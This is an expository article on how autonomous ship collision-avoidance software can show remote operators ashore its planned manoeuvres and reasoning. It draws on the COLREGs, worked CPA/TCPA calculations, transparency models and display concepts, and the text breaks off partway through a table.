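# Showing Remote Operators the Planned Manoeuvres and Reasoning of Autonomous Ship Collision Avoidance

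## What the remote supervisor has to decide

A collision avoidance system (CAS) is software that detects a risk of collision between ships, chooses a manoeuvre, and either proposes it or carries it out. On a ship with a small crew or none, a person ashore may oversee the software. This supervisor usually works in a remote operation centre (ROC), a control room on land with data links to one or more ships, and can approve a manoeuvre, reject it or take over. Navigators and ROC supervisors call a ship in their charge "own ship" and any other vessel it has detected a "target".

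An officer on a conventional bridge uses radar and electronic charts to work out the collision risk, and then chooses what to do. With a CAS, the software does both, and the supervisor has to judge the choice it has made. In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues argue that supervisors cannot do this adequately without insight into how the system processes its information. They base this on an earlier analysis of the supervisor's task, not on an experiment.

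The Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (the MASS Code), in effect since 1 July 2026, describes the remote supervisor's job. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted it in May. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the Code applies to cargo ships and is voluntary for now, with a mandatory version expected to enter into force in 2032. Under the full text, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), remote operators should be able to understand and interpret the system's output, supervise the system, verify its decisions, and intervene or override it. A human master remains responsible for the ship in every mode of operation, even from ashore.

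### The rules a manoeuvre must satisfy

The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs) specify which of two vessels keeps clear and how. Rule 1, as reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Collision Regulations*, applies them to all vessels on the high seas and on connected waters that seagoing vessels can navigate. A ship without a crew is not exempt, and under the MASS Code it has no privilege over conventional ships.

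Seven rules matter most for judging a manoeuvre. The outlines of Rules 8 and 13 to 17 below largely follow Eriksen, Bitar and colleagues (2019), who turned the rules into software for autonomous surface vehicles (ASVs) in *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13–17*. Port is left and starboard is right when facing forward, and the beam is the direction straight out to the side.

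| Rule | In plain words |
|---|---|
| 8, action to avoid collision | Act in ample time, and make the change of course or speed large enough for the other ship to notice. A string of small alterations will not do. Given room, prefer a change of course. |
| 13, overtaking | A vessel coming up from more than 22.5 degrees behind another's beam is overtaking and keeps clear, on either side. |
| 14, head-on | Two power-driven vessels on opposite or nearly opposite courses both turn to starboard and pass port to port. |
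| 15, crossing | The vessel that has the other on her own starboard side gives way, and avoids crossing ahead if she can. |
| 16, give-way vessel | Act early and substantially. |
| 17, stand-on vessel | Hold course and speed. She may act once it is apparent that the other vessel is not doing so, and must act once the other vessel alone can no longer prevent a collision. |
| 19, restricted visibility | Go at a safe speed. A vessel that detects another by radar alone, and finds a close-quarters situation developing, acts in ample time and avoids, as far as possible, turning to port for a vessel forward of her beam (unless she is overtaking it). |

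Rules 13 to 17 apply only between vessels in sight of one another. In fog, Rule 19 applies instead, and neither vessel has the right to stand on. A supervisor ashore cannot see the conditions around the ship directly to judge which rules apply. Porathe (2023) therefore includes the weather at the ship on the alarm display proposed in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*.

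Almost none of these rules contain numbers. Phrases such as "ample time" and "early and substantial" leave a trained officer room for judgement, but a programmer has to choose specific values. Porathe doubts that one set of values can fit everywhere, because the right ones depend on traffic, weather and the nearness of land. A passing distance that is efficient in theory may also seem provocative to the officer on the other ship. A good navigator can therefore have reason to reject a manoeuvre that meets every threshold in the software.

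### A crossing encounter in numbers

One encounter serves as the example from here on. Own ship heads 000 degrees (due north) at 12 knots. A target 6 nautical miles away, bearing 045 degrees (north-east), heads 270 degrees (due west) at 11 knots. Both ships are power-driven, visibility is good, and there is open water all round.

Two quantities describe how dangerous this is. The closest point of approach (CPA) is, as used here, the smallest distance that the two vessels will reach if both keep their present course and speed. The time to closest point of approach (TCPA) is how long that will take. Both come from relative motion, that is, from the target's movement as it would look to someone who treated own ship as fixed. Let **r** be the target's position measured from own ship, and **v** the target's velocity minus own ship's velocity. Then

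TCPA = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

CPA = |**r** + **v** × TCPA|

The dot stands for multiplying the east parts together, multiplying the north parts together, and adding the two products. The minus sign makes the time positive while the vessels are closing. (Eriksen and colleagues print the same expression without it, which would give a closing target a negative time.) With east written first and north second, the example works out as follows:

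- **r** = (6 sin 45°, 6 cos 45°) = (4.243, 4.243) nautical miles
- **v** = (−11, 0) − (0, 12) = (−11, −12) knots
- |**v**|² = 121 + 144 = 265, a closing speed of about 16.3 knots
- **r** · **v** = 4.243 × (−11) + 4.243 × (−12) = −97.6
- TCPA = 97.6 / 265 = 0.368 hours, or about 22 minutes
- **r** + **v** × TCPA = (4.243 − 4.051, 4.243 − 4.419) = (0.192, −0.176)
- CPA = √(0.192² + 0.176²) = 0.26 nautical miles, or about 480 metres

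At that moment the target lies to the south-east. Own ship has just crossed its bow, about 0.35 nautical miles ahead of it.

The target is on own ship's starboard side and the courses meet at a right angle, so this is a crossing situation rather than a head-on or overtaking one. Own ship must give way under Rule 15 and take early and substantial action under Rule 16. It would usually turn to starboard and pass behind the target. The target must at first hold its course and speed.

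The calculated 480 metres is too uncertain to treat as a safety margin. If the target's speed were measured as 11 knots but were actually 12, the two vessels would reach the crossing point together and the CPA would be zero; at 10 knots, it would be 0.54 nautical miles. The calculation also treats each ship as a point, but a large hull would take up a good part of the distance. Rule 7, as summarised on IMO's *COLREG* page, warns against assumptions based on scanty information, especially scanty radar information.

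### From detection to steering

The MASS Code divides a control action into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Van de Merwe and colleagues use nearly the same four stages to sort the information a display might show. For collision avoidance it helps to split the analysis in two, which gives five steps: detect, assess the risk, classify the encounter, plan and steer. The design by Eriksen and colleagues is a convenient example because they publish its logic in full. It is a research system for a small, fast boat, and commercial systems may differ from it in every detail. They tested it in three simulated scenarios, some with vessels that ignored the COLREGs, and it avoided collision in all three.

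Detection draws on several sensors at once. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) lists, among others, day and night cameras, laser ranging, sound detectors and AIS, the radio system by which ships broadcast their identity and position. Software merges these streams into one list of targets, each with a position, a course and a speed. Everything later depends on that list, so even sound planning will not avoid a fishing boat that is missing from it.

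The system then assesses risk by calculating each target's CPA and TCPA and comparing them with limits the designers chose. A target counts as a risk only if both values are within their limits, so a tiny CPA three hours away does not trigger anything, and neither does a wide pass two minutes away. Eriksen and colleagues set separate limits for dropping a target from the risk list, so that a vessel near the threshold is not repeatedly added and removed.

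The system then determines which rule applies by labelling each target safe, overtaking, head-on, give-way, stand-on or emergency. The label depends on the target's bearing and its course relative to own ship. In the example, a target 45 degrees off the starboard bow and crossing from right to left is labelled "give-way", meaning that own ship must keep clear.

The software and a navigator can classify the same encounter differently when it falls near the border between two categories. Court decisions suggest that a head-on situation exists within about 6 degrees of opposite courses, but Eriksen and colleagues use a wider region of 22.5 degrees to make the classification more robust. If a target is fine on the port bow and its course is 10 degrees off the reciprocal, the software may call it head-on and turn to starboard, while an officer who sees a crossing would expect own ship to stand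 on. Both classifications are reasonable, but a supervisor who sees only the turn cannot tell that the disagreement is about how to classify the encounter.

Planning takes place in three layers. The top layer plans an energy-saving route around land and other fixed obstacles, usually before departure. The middle layer runs repeatedly during the voyage and adjusts that route to avoid moving vessels. It penalises candidate paths for straying from the route and for changing course or speed. The penalties on course and speed changes favour manoeuvres that another ship can readily see, as Rule 8 requires. In a give-way encounter, positions ahead of the target carry a higher penalty than those behind it, which pushes the path astern of the target. The bottom layer plans only a short way ahead and handles emergencies, including a give-way vessel that fails to give way.

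This division explains behaviour that could otherwise alarm a supervisor. When own ship is the stand-on vessel, the middle layer does nothing by design, and the ship continues towards a vessel that should be turning. The bottom layer acts only when the target comes close. Until quite late, a supervisor ashore cannot tell whether the system is correctly standing on or has failed to detect the target.

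A new run can replace the plan even after steering, the last step, has begun. The middle layer holds the current labels constant throughout each prediction and rechecks them at the next run, so the path on the screen shows only the current plan.

### Approving, vetoing, or standing by

How much of this a person has to judge, and how fast, depends on the supervision arrangement.

Where the supervisor approves every manoeuvre, the CAS proposes one and waits. The supervisor has full authority, but in the crossing encounter an unanswered proposal leaves the give-way vessel holding its course towards a 0.26-mile passing, in breach of Rule 16. A late approval can also cause problems. If the supervisor takes four minutes to approve a turn, the ships have closed by more than a mile, and a turn that was ample at first may no longer be enough. The system then either recalculates, so that the manoeuvre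 differs slightly from the one the supervisor approved, or carries out an old plan.

Under a time-limited veto, the supervisor's silence counts as consent. The CAS announces what it will do and when, and does it unless the supervisor objects. Porathe's sketch of such a display has a red pie chart that counts down to the manoeuvre, beside the system's analysis, its recommended action and alternatives that the operator can select with a click. The ship also acts if the data link is lost or nobody is at the supervisor's station. The arrangement is weakest when the plan is wrong, because the objection has to arrive before the countdown ends. The time limit therefore has to allow for noticing the alert, understanding the traffic, judging the plan and reaching for the control.

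Shipowners are attracted to a third arrangement, in which a supervisor watches several ships and takes over on an alert. Zhang and colleagues distinguish this remote supervision from remote control, where the operator steers in real time. They also distinguish a backup operator, who follows the incoming information and decides whether to step in, from one who stays on standby until the system asks for help. MUNIN, a European research project that ran from 2013 to 2015, envisaged one operator for six ships on the open ocean, fewer ships in complex waters and probably one when mooring. Porathe expects a mature system to run itself 99 per cent of the time.

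Several ships can need attention at once. Under the MASS Code, workstations should sort alerts by ship and be able to pass the alerts of selected ships to another station, and each situation should produce no more than one alert where practicable. Overriding the navigation system should be simple and give the operator control immediately. An operator could still take control without knowing what to do next. The Code addresses this by providing that operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situational awareness before assuming responsibility, but it does not specify how much time is ample.

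### Ships supervised from shore in 2026

Most of the vessels now supervised from land are small and do survey, inspection or surveillance work. Ocean Infinity, a marine robotics and survey company, runs coastal surveillance in the Middle East with several uncrewed vessels under one shore centre. Haagensen (2026), an Ocean Infinity executive, writes in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People* that operators there monitor activity and intervene when required. OMS Group opened a centre in Singapore in September, where certified master mariners pilot its long-range survey vessels, according to the company announcement in MarineLink, *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore* (2026).

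Norway has gone furthest towards crewless cargo ships. In July 2026, Krogness reported in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* that Reach Remote 1, a 24-metre vessel for mapping and inspecting the seabed, was operating under remote control with no crew aboard. The all-electric Marit was built to cross the Oslofjord with nobody aboard, but still carried two people who could take control, pending final approval. The SEAMLESS research project is preparing for one shore crew to supervise several ships. The crew sees only the most critical information in normal running, and when a ship has trouble, the screens switch to a full picture of that ship. If several ships have trouble at once, another shore crew takes over some of them.

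On larger merchant ships, the CAS is still used mainly to advise the crew. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* classes most recent ventures in AI navigation as assisted navigation, which supports the bridge team rather than replacing it, though some companies aim to go beyond this. IMO likewise describes the number of crewless or remotely operated ships as limited, with a growing number in trials. Designers are therefore preparing for a supervisor ashore who judges the avoiding manoeuvres of several cargo ships, but they can rarely observe one at work, so most of what is known about the job has to come from simulators and other industries.

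### Judging a plan from a cold start

An officer who has watched a target for twenty minutes knows things that no single screen shows, such as that the target slowed a while ago, that a ferry usually leaves the harbour about now, and that the last vessel to pass here behaved oddly. A supervisor who has been busy with another ship knows none of this, a state that human factors researchers call being out of the loop. Porathe notes that people are poor at monitoring automation that works well, and that someone who is out of the loop may fail to detect a problem, misread it, or step in too late.

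Situation awareness (SA) describes more exactly what is missing. The usual definition, which the MASS Code adopts in substance, has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen. In the crossing encounter, level 1 is perceiving a target at 6 miles, bearing 045 degrees, heading west at 11 knots. Level 2 is understanding that it is crossing from starboard and own ship must give way. Level 3 is projecting a CPA of 0.26 nautical miles in 22 minutes if nobody acts. For a supervisor, level 3 also includes what the CAS is about to do, so someone who reads the traffic perfectly may still be surprised by own ship's manoeuvre.

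Building up these levels takes time. Porathe asks whether the response time should be six seconds or six minutes, and answers that it depends on how complex the situation is and how far out of the loop the person is. Seconds could be enough for an officer already following the encounter, but someone monitoring several vessels is more likely to need minutes. In the example, the distance to the target hardly changes in six seconds, but in six minutes it falls from 6 nautical miles to about 4.4. For staffing, Porathe proposes a schedule of operator readiness levels, so that the ship's automation can allow for the likely response time of the person on duty.

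The Viking Sky accident involved no CAS, but it shows why a human supervisor is useful. In March 2019 the cruise ship lost all propulsion in a storm off the Norwegian coast with 1,373 people aboard. According to Porathe's reconstruction from the interim investigation and press reports, low lubricating oil triggered an automatic shutdown meant to protect the diesel generators, with no prompt for the crew to judge whether this was a good place to stop. The ship came within about a ship's length of grounding before the engineers restarted the engines. The shutdown was reasonable for the machinery but nearly disastrous for the ship, and a person who understood both could have postponed it. The case supports giving people an override, but it is weaker evidence that someone called in without knowing the situation would have used it well.

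The supervisor has to judge whether the system has detected every vessel that matters, with roughly the right course and speed, and whether it has applied the right rule. The planned manoeuvre must also be early enough and large enough for the target's crew to recognise, and must not lead into a new conflict with a third vessel or with shallow water. A problem on any of these points is a reason to intervene only if there is still time to do something better.

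A supervisor may approve a bad plan, and automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes, makes that more likely. Rejecting a good plan is also dangerous. If own ship has begun its starboard turn and the supervisor, arriving late and unconvinced, cancels it, the officer on the target sees a ship that turned and turned back. That is close to the series of small, unreadable alterations that Rule 8 is there to prevent, and the officer has to guess whether own ship is giving way at all. The supervisor may also be out of practice at handling a ship. Porathe thinks fully manual steering is probably beyond remote operators who lost the skill long ago, and suggests that they instead set a new heading and speed or drag a waypoint on the chart.

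## Deciding which parts of the system's reasoning to disclose

Every step from detection to steering produces information that a display could show. Van de Merwe and colleagues expect that showing all of it at once would overload the supervisor, while showing a single item would leave the supervisor's understanding incomplete. The designer therefore needs some principle for choosing what to show.

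### Transparency and explanation

In *Explainable and Transparent AI* (2019), Mica Endsley, the human factors researcher who defined the three levels of SA, distinguishes transparency from explainability. She describes explainability as often backward-looking, focused on why the system acted as it did, and separate from the system's outputs. Transparency works in real time, covers the operator's SA needs much more broadly, and belongs in the working display. On a ship, the planned track and a mark on the target provide transparency, while an explanation might state that the CAS chose to turn rather than slow down because the other crew will notice a turn sooner.

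The distinction between the real-time display and explanations matters because they take different amounts of time to absorb. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies review of research on people working with AI, predicts that operators under time pressure will decide mainly from the display. It expects explanations mostly to help them next time, by improving their mental model, meaning their general idea of how the system works. When operators have time to read, both can affect the decision.

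Ship encounters may or may not leave a supervisor time to read an explanation. In the crossing encounter, the ships are 22 minutes from their closest point of approach, though there is much less time to make an early and substantial turn. A supervisor with one ship could therefore read a short explanation before approving the manoeuvre, but a supervisor with six ships and a countdown running probably could not.

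Transparency and explanation overlap when the system gives reasons for an action. Van de Merwe and colleagues include these reasons in transparency, as does the US Army model described below. A workable division is to always display brief reasons, such as "crossing, give way", and to treat any comparison with a rejected manoeuvre as an explanation.

According to the National Academies, some researchers doubt that real-time disclosure can do much, because people in demanding operations have too little attention to spare for evaluating an AI system. These researchers think understanding has to come from training and briefings beforehand or from reviews afterwards. This is a good argument for leaving fixed rules off the screen. If a CAS always treats courses within 22.5 degrees of opposite as head-on, the supervisor can learn that once. Training can't tell the supervisor which targets the system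 has detected on a given night, so that information still belongs on the screen.

### The SAT model

The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model came out of US Army research on soldiers working with robots and planning software. An "agent" here is any software or robot that pursues a goal with some independence, which includes a CAS. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, set out the original version of 2014 and then revise it. The original has three levels:

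- **Level 1** is the agent's current state, goals, intentions and plans.
- **Level 2** is its reasoning, including the constraints and opportunities it took into account.
- **Level 3** is what it expects to happen: the predicted outcome, the chance of success and the uncertainty in both.

The SAT levels are modelled on the three levels of SA. A person's SA builds up from perception to projection, but the SAT levels are independent, so a designer can show levels 1 and 3 without level 2. The SAT levels also describe the agent rather than the world around it, so it is unclear where other ships belong, which matters a great deal at sea.

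The definitions leave unclear where a CAS's list of detected targets belongs, but by analogy with one of the Army displays, it belongs at level 1. That display was for a robotic mule that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Level 1 showed the robot's location, resources and goal, along with what it perceived of its surroundings and the squad. Level 2 added the robot's main motive, such as saving time. Level 3 added predicted resource use and time of arrival, and a further version added uncertainty. Experiments with displays of this kind mostly favoured showing more levels, though in one convoy task, adding the age of the information cancelled the benefit of giving a reason.

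The 2018 revision treats the three levels as parts of a loop. A new plan changes which constraints matter and which outcomes to expect, and if an expected outcome doesn't occur, the agent reconsiders its plan. Suppose own ship turns to pass behind the target, and the target then turns as well. The predicted passing distance no longer holds, so the CAS needs a new plan, with new reasons and a new prediction. Displaying the new track with the old reason would be worse than displaying no reason.

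The revision also makes transparency two-way. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent plans around three constraints, and a person who can see them tells it to ignore one that no longer matters. A supervisor might likewise learn by radio that the target is about to stop for a pilot. If the CAS can take this as input, it can replan. Otherwise the supervisor can only veto the plan or take over. In *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems*, Van de Merwe (2023) makes the related point, drawn from Endsley, that transparency has limited effect without some means of control.

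Finally, the revised model covers the division of work, so that the person and the agent each know which tasks are theirs. This part of the model is the least tested. Chen and colleagues' experiments studied information passing from agent to person, and they had not yet added the planned controls for human input to the mule's display. The case for passing information from person to agent is based on research into human teams.

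### Four stages from sensor to rudder

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) is about which functions to automate, and how far. Its four stages are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action, which are nearly the same as those in the MASS Code. Van de Merwe reused them for a different purpose, to sort what a system discloses.

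Van de Merwe presents a maritime version that renames the stages, citing a guideline on autonomous ships from the classification society DNV. *Condition detection* outputs the detected objects, and *condition analysis* outputs the risk picture. *Action planning* outputs the planned actions, and *action control* carries them out.

The stages help most when something has gone wrong. An unexpected turn to starboard may come from an incorrect target speed (detection), a crossing that the software labelled head-on (analysis), or a poorly chosen path (planning). The supervisor needs to check something different for each fault.

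In *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance* (2023), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues turn the stages into transparency layers, groups of items that a designer can add or remove together. A minimum set covers the system's decisions and planned action, and further layers show the reasoning behind them. In their concept displays, the minimum set contains the planned track for the next 18 minutes, the intention to give way, and the current and next actions. The analysis layer adds the relevant targets, the type of conflict with each, and own ship's room to manoeuvre. The acquisition layer adds all other detected targets and the state of the sensors.

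Action control has no layer of its own because at that stage the system only executes and does not process information. That is true of the software, but the supervisor still needs to see the planned heading next to the actual one when the ship fails to follow a sound plan, for example because its steering gear jams or a strong wind holds the bow. The minimum layer partly provides this by listing the current action beside the next.

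### What navigators need to know

The two models provide categories of information but don't specify what belongs in each. To work that out, van de Merwe's team used goal-directed task analysis, which starts from a person's goals and works down to the information they need. Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, lists the source material as observations and interviews on the bridge, 11 navigators and the COLREGs. The 2023 presentation adds procedures, traffic situations, case studies, and workshops in which subject experts validated the result.

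The analysis goes from goals to decisions, from decisions to tasks, and from tasks to information. Applied to the crossing encounter, one strand of it might look like this for an officer on the bridge:

1. **Goal:** pass the target safely and as the rules require.
2. **Decision:** does own ship have to give way?
3. **Task:** work out from which side the target is approaching, and whether either ship is overtaking.
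4. **Information:** the target's bearing and course, own ship's course, the type of each vessel, and the visibility.

The team examined supervision as well as conventional navigation. A supervisor has the same goal as a navigator, but must decide whether the CAS is right that own ship has to give way. This requires everything in the fourth line, plus the label that the CAS applied and the data it used. The supervisor therefore has more to check than the officer on the bridge, but less time for each ship.

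The method is limited because it relies on people who navigate ships today, with a direct view from the bridge, to establish what someone will need in a job that hardly exists yet. Navigators can describe very well what they look for in the traffic, but they have less reason to think of what a supervisor needs to know about the software, such as whether it can handle the current conditions.

Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) is a useful check because it starts from the automation. It lists what a system should make visible, including the information it perceives, its interpretation and projections, its current mode, its goals, how well it is performing, and its ability to cope with present and upcoming situations. The last item fits poorly into a model of four processing stages because it concerns the limits of all four together. Van de Merwe leaves open whether the supervisor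 should notice that a CAS has left the conditions it was designed for, or whether the system should report it. Having the system report it seems safer wherever designers can measure the limit, as with wave height. Unfamiliar traffic is harder to report reliably, because software that misinterprets a situation may also misjudge its ability to handle it.

A task analysis also cannot rank the information it identifies. Van de Merwe and colleagues acknowledge that theirs establishes what information to make available, but not how much to show or when.

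### One encounter sorted by both models

Suppose the CAS in the crossing encounter plans to turn own ship 30 degrees to starboard, to a course of 030 degrees, and keep its speed at 12 knots. If own ship could turn instantly, the CPA would rise from 0.26 to 1.4 nautical miles, with a TCPA of about 18 minutes, and own ship would pass behind the target. The table applies each model's definitions to what a display might show.

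| Item | SAT model | Four-stage model |
|---|---|---|
| Target at 6 miles, bearing 045°, course 270°, 11 knots | Level 1: perceived surroundings | Condition detection |
| Target's speed uncertain by 1 knot | Level 3: uncertainty | Condition detection |
| CPA 0.26 miles in 22 minutes if neither ship acts | Level 3: projection | Condition analysis |
| Crossing encounter, own ship gives way | Level 2: reasoning | Condition analysis |
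| Open water to starboard | Level 2: constraints and opportunities | Condition analysis |
| Turn to 030° | Level 1: plan | Action planning |
| CPA 1.4 miles after the turn | Level 3: projection | Action planning |
| Turn preferred to slowing, because it is easier to see | Level 2: reasoning | Action planning |
| Heading now 015° and still turning | Level 1: current state | Action control |
| CAS will turn in two minutes unless the supervisor objects | Division of work, added in 2018 | No clear place |

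SAT and the four-stage model differ most in where they place the plan. SAT puts the turn to 030 degrees at level 1, together with the target's position, because both are basic facts about what the agent is doing and perceiving. The four-stage model puts the target's position at the start of the calculation and the turn at the end. A designer who builds "level 1" as a single layer will show the input and the output without the steps that connect them.

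CPA causes a more practical problem. SAT places both the passing distance that makes the encounter dangerous and the distance that the manoeuvre should achieve at level 3, because both are projections. But navigators use the first to decide whether there is a problem at all, so a display that showed it only at the most detailed setting would be odd to work with. The four-stage model fits their work better here because it separates the two distances.

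Uncertainty arises throughout the process, although SAT places it at level 3. The National Academies describe a scheme by Endsley and Jones that distinguishes uncertainty in the data, in the interpretation, in the projection and in the outcome of the decision. In the example, the uncertain data is the target's speed. Interpretation becomes uncertain when an encounter lies near the border between crossing and head-on. Projection depends on whether the target will hold its course, and the outcome depends on whether the turn will produce 1.4 miles. A single confidence figure for the whole plan would not show which of these is most uncertain, and a supervisor can check only some of them.

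SAT levels and SA levels are easy to confuse when comparing studies. The planned turn is at SAT level 1, but it helps the supervisor reach SA level 3 because it shows where own ship will be. *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2024) found that participants preferred the transparency layers that improved SA level 3, which is the person's ability to look ahead. This does not mean that they preferred SAT level 3.

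For ships, the four stages are the better basis for layers because they match how the software works and make it possible to trace an error to its source. SAT is more useful for checking whether the finished display includes predictions and uncertainty, and whether the supervisor can respond to the system.

### Whether the decision should come first

The four stages run from sensor to rudder, but a display can present them in a different order. Van de Merwe and colleagues propose starting with the decision and the planned action. They reason that a supervisor probably wants to know first whether the system can avoid the collision, and these two stages show that. A supervisor who wants to know how the system arrived at them can then look at the analysis, and one who needs all the details can also look at the input data.

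Starting with the plan suits a supervisor who has not been following the encounter. In the example, the supervisor can see at a glance from "turning to 030 degrees, passing 1.4 miles behind the target" what own ship is about to do. An equally brief look at the input data would give a position, a course and a speed, and the supervisor would have to work out the rest. If most plans are sound, starting with the plan also usually saves effort. Madsen and colleagues found a preference for layers that help people look ahead, which is consistent with this approach, but they also observed a tendency towards passive decision-making.

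Otherwise, the support for the order is argument rather than measurement. Van de Merwe and colleagues call the order a plausible starting point. They had two navigators talk through five traffic situations with the layers displayed, but they used these sessions to correct and improve the drawings, not to compare one order with another.

One objection to showing the plan is that it influences the person who is supposed to judge it. According to *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, people tend to anchor on a system's recommendation and then look for information to agree or disagree with it, which produces confirmation bias. Chen and colleagues cite a flight-planning study by Smith, McCoy and Layton in which 36 per cent of participants who saw the software's poor recommendation before exploring on their own chose it. Chen and colleagues do not give the share who chose the same plan without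 seeing the recommendation, so it is hard to tell how much difference seeing it made. Still, a supervisor who starts from "turning to 030 degrees" is likely to ask whether that turn is acceptable, and less likely to ask what a good navigator would do.

A more basic weakness of working backwards is that the supervisor has no reason to go back unless something in the decision looks wrong. Suppose a small fishing boat without AIS lies stopped 2 miles from own ship, bearing 030 degrees, and the CAS has not detected it. On the present course, own ship would clear the boat by a mile. The planned turn would point own ship straight at it, ten minutes away. Yet the decision layer shows a turn in the correct direction that passes a comfortable 1.4 miles from the only target the system has detected, so the supervisor has no reason to check further.

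The concept displays reduce this danger somewhat because they place the layers over a radar picture. If the radar has picked up the boat, the supervisor may see its echo even though the software has not recognised it as a target. But only the fullest version marks every detected target. In the other versions, the supervisor cannot tell whether an unmarked echo is a vessel that the system has classified as harmless or one that it has missed. This is a good reason to show the detection marks permanently instead of only in the last layer. The National Academies cite Endsley and Wickens on the value of showing which raw data a system is using, so that people can see its limits.

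Sometimes the display should show the input data before the plan, most clearly when an alert concerns a sensor. If radar and AIS disagree about the target's position, the supervisor already knows that the plan may rest on a false position, and studying the plan first wastes time. Endsley's example of transparency pairs the Boeing 737 MAX 8's MCAS software with a warning that the aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors disagree. In two fatal crashes, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one such sensor. MCAS's action was consistent with its input, so the explanation lay in the sensor data.

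The rules also change in fog, so a supervisor has to know the visibility to interpret "give way" or "stand on". A supervisor who takes over also needs to see the traffic before the system's plan, because they have to plan the new manoeuvre around the ships that are actually there.

The stand-on case is less clear, because the decision layer looks the same as it would if the system had missed the other vessel. Adding a "stand on" label to the display helps, because it shows the operator that the system has detected a vessel. If two vessels are approaching, the label must also identify which one it refers to.

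The best order therefore depends on why the supervisor is looking. For a routine approval, the plan can come first if the display also shows the encounter label, the target concerned and the detection marks. For a sensor alert or a takeover, the screen should open on the input data. When there is time, a designer could also hold back the plan until the supervisor has looked at the traffic, which would reduce anchoring. Under a time-limited veto, however, that delay leaves the supervisor less time to object.

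## Drawing the planned manoeuvre

For a routine approval, the display can show the plan first, so the drawing has to make sense to an operator who has only just looked at the screen. Navigators already use a radar function that shows the outcome of a manoeuvre before they make it.

### The trial manoeuvre

In a trial manoeuvre, the navigator enters a new course or speed and, if needed, a delay before own ship starts the manoeuvre. The radar then predicts how the manoeuvre would affect every tracked target, allowing for own ship's handling, while still tracking the real traffic. A label identifies the picture as a simulation, and a countdown shows the time left until the manoeuvre has to start. Some radars offer a static version, which shows the result immediately, and a dynamic one, which moves all the vessels forward and marks their positions minute by minute. The prediction assumes that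 the targets keep their present courses and speeds.

In the crossing encounter, a navigator could enter a course of 030 degrees, an unchanged 12 knots and no delay. If own ship turned instantly, the calculation would run as follows:

- own ship's new velocity = (12 sin 30°, 12 cos 30°) = (6, 10.39) knots
- **v** = (−11, 0) − (6, 10.39) = (−17, −10.39) knots
- |**v**|² = 289 + 108 = 397, a closing speed of about 19.9 knots
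- **r** · **v** = 4.243 × (−17) + 4.243 × (−10.39) = −116.2
- TCPA = 116.2 / 397 = 0.293 hours, or about 17.6 minutes
- **r** + **v** × TCPA = (4.243 − 4.976, 4.243 − 3.042) = (−0.73, 1.20)
- CPA = √(0.73² + 1.20²) = 1.4 nautical miles

At that moment the target is north-west of own ship and still heading west, so own ship passes behind it. About seven minutes later own ship crosses its wake, 2.7 nautical miles behind the target.

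The delay setting is useful because it shows a supervisor how much waiting reduces the CPA. In this encounter, each minute that own ship holds its old course reduces the eventual CPA by about 0.075 nautical miles (140 metres), so a four-minute delay reduces it from 1.4 to 1.1 nautical miles. Under a time-limited veto, the display should give the CPA for a turn that starts when the countdown ends, since that is the turn the supervisor is asked to accept.

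A display for supervisors could open with the system's plan already entered as a trial manoeuvre and let the supervisor change the figures. Practised users can work quickly with this function. One standard exercise gives trainee officers a minute to find a course that clears at least ten targets by a set distance. A supervisor who had just switched from another ship would need longer, because they would first have to understand the traffic.

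### Van de Merwe's minimum layer

Van de Merwe and colleagues illustrated their minimum layer with a head-on encounter. A line ahead of own ship shows the 18-minute planned track in three six-minute steps, each as long as one radar vector, the line that shows how far a vessel will travel in a set time. The letters "GW" mean that own ship intends to give way, and a panel on the left lists the current and next actions, including speed. A supervisor can see that the CAS is about to turn 12 degrees to starboard.

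The panel matters because small turns are hard to see on a chart. At 12 knots, a 12-degree turn takes a ship only a quarter of a nautical mile off its old line in six minutes. That is a slight bend on a radar picture many miles across, but the panel's "now 000, next 012" shows it clearly. The figures also help the supervisor judge whether the turn is large enough for the other crew to notice, as Rule 8 requires.

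For the crossing encounter, the layer would show "GW", a track bending to 030 degrees, and a next action of 030 degrees at 12 knots. The 18-minute track is just long enough to include the CPA after the turn, at 17.6 minutes, but not the one that would occur without the turn, at 22 minutes. A safer rule would extend the track past both CPAs so that the supervisor can see what the manoeuvre is preventing.

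The track also covers more time than a target's vector. If the vectors are six minutes long, the supervisor can compare the two ships directly for the first step but has to extend the target's vector by eye for the second and third.

### Four drawings of the same turn

A static route line shows where own ship will go, but not when. On the present course, own ship's line crosses the target's, and own ship reaches the crossing point about two minutes before the target. After the turn to 030 degrees, the lines still cross, but the target reaches that point almost 15 minutes before own ship. The first passing is dangerously close and the second is comfortable, yet both look like two crossing lines. A plan to slow down without turning would be invisible, because the line would not change.

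Marking positions on both tracks for the same moments solves this. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) presents a display that draws own ship's planned track as dots whose spacing depends on speed, and each target's predicted track as dots in that target's colour. Four experienced officers tried it, and one said the track was enough to understand the manoeuvre in the first scenario. This is a single comment about a simple encounter, but it suggests that a good drawing can sometimes replace a written reason.

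Marks every six minutes would give these distances between the ships in the crossing encounter:

| Minutes from now | If neither ship acts (nautical miles) | After an immediate turn to 030° (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
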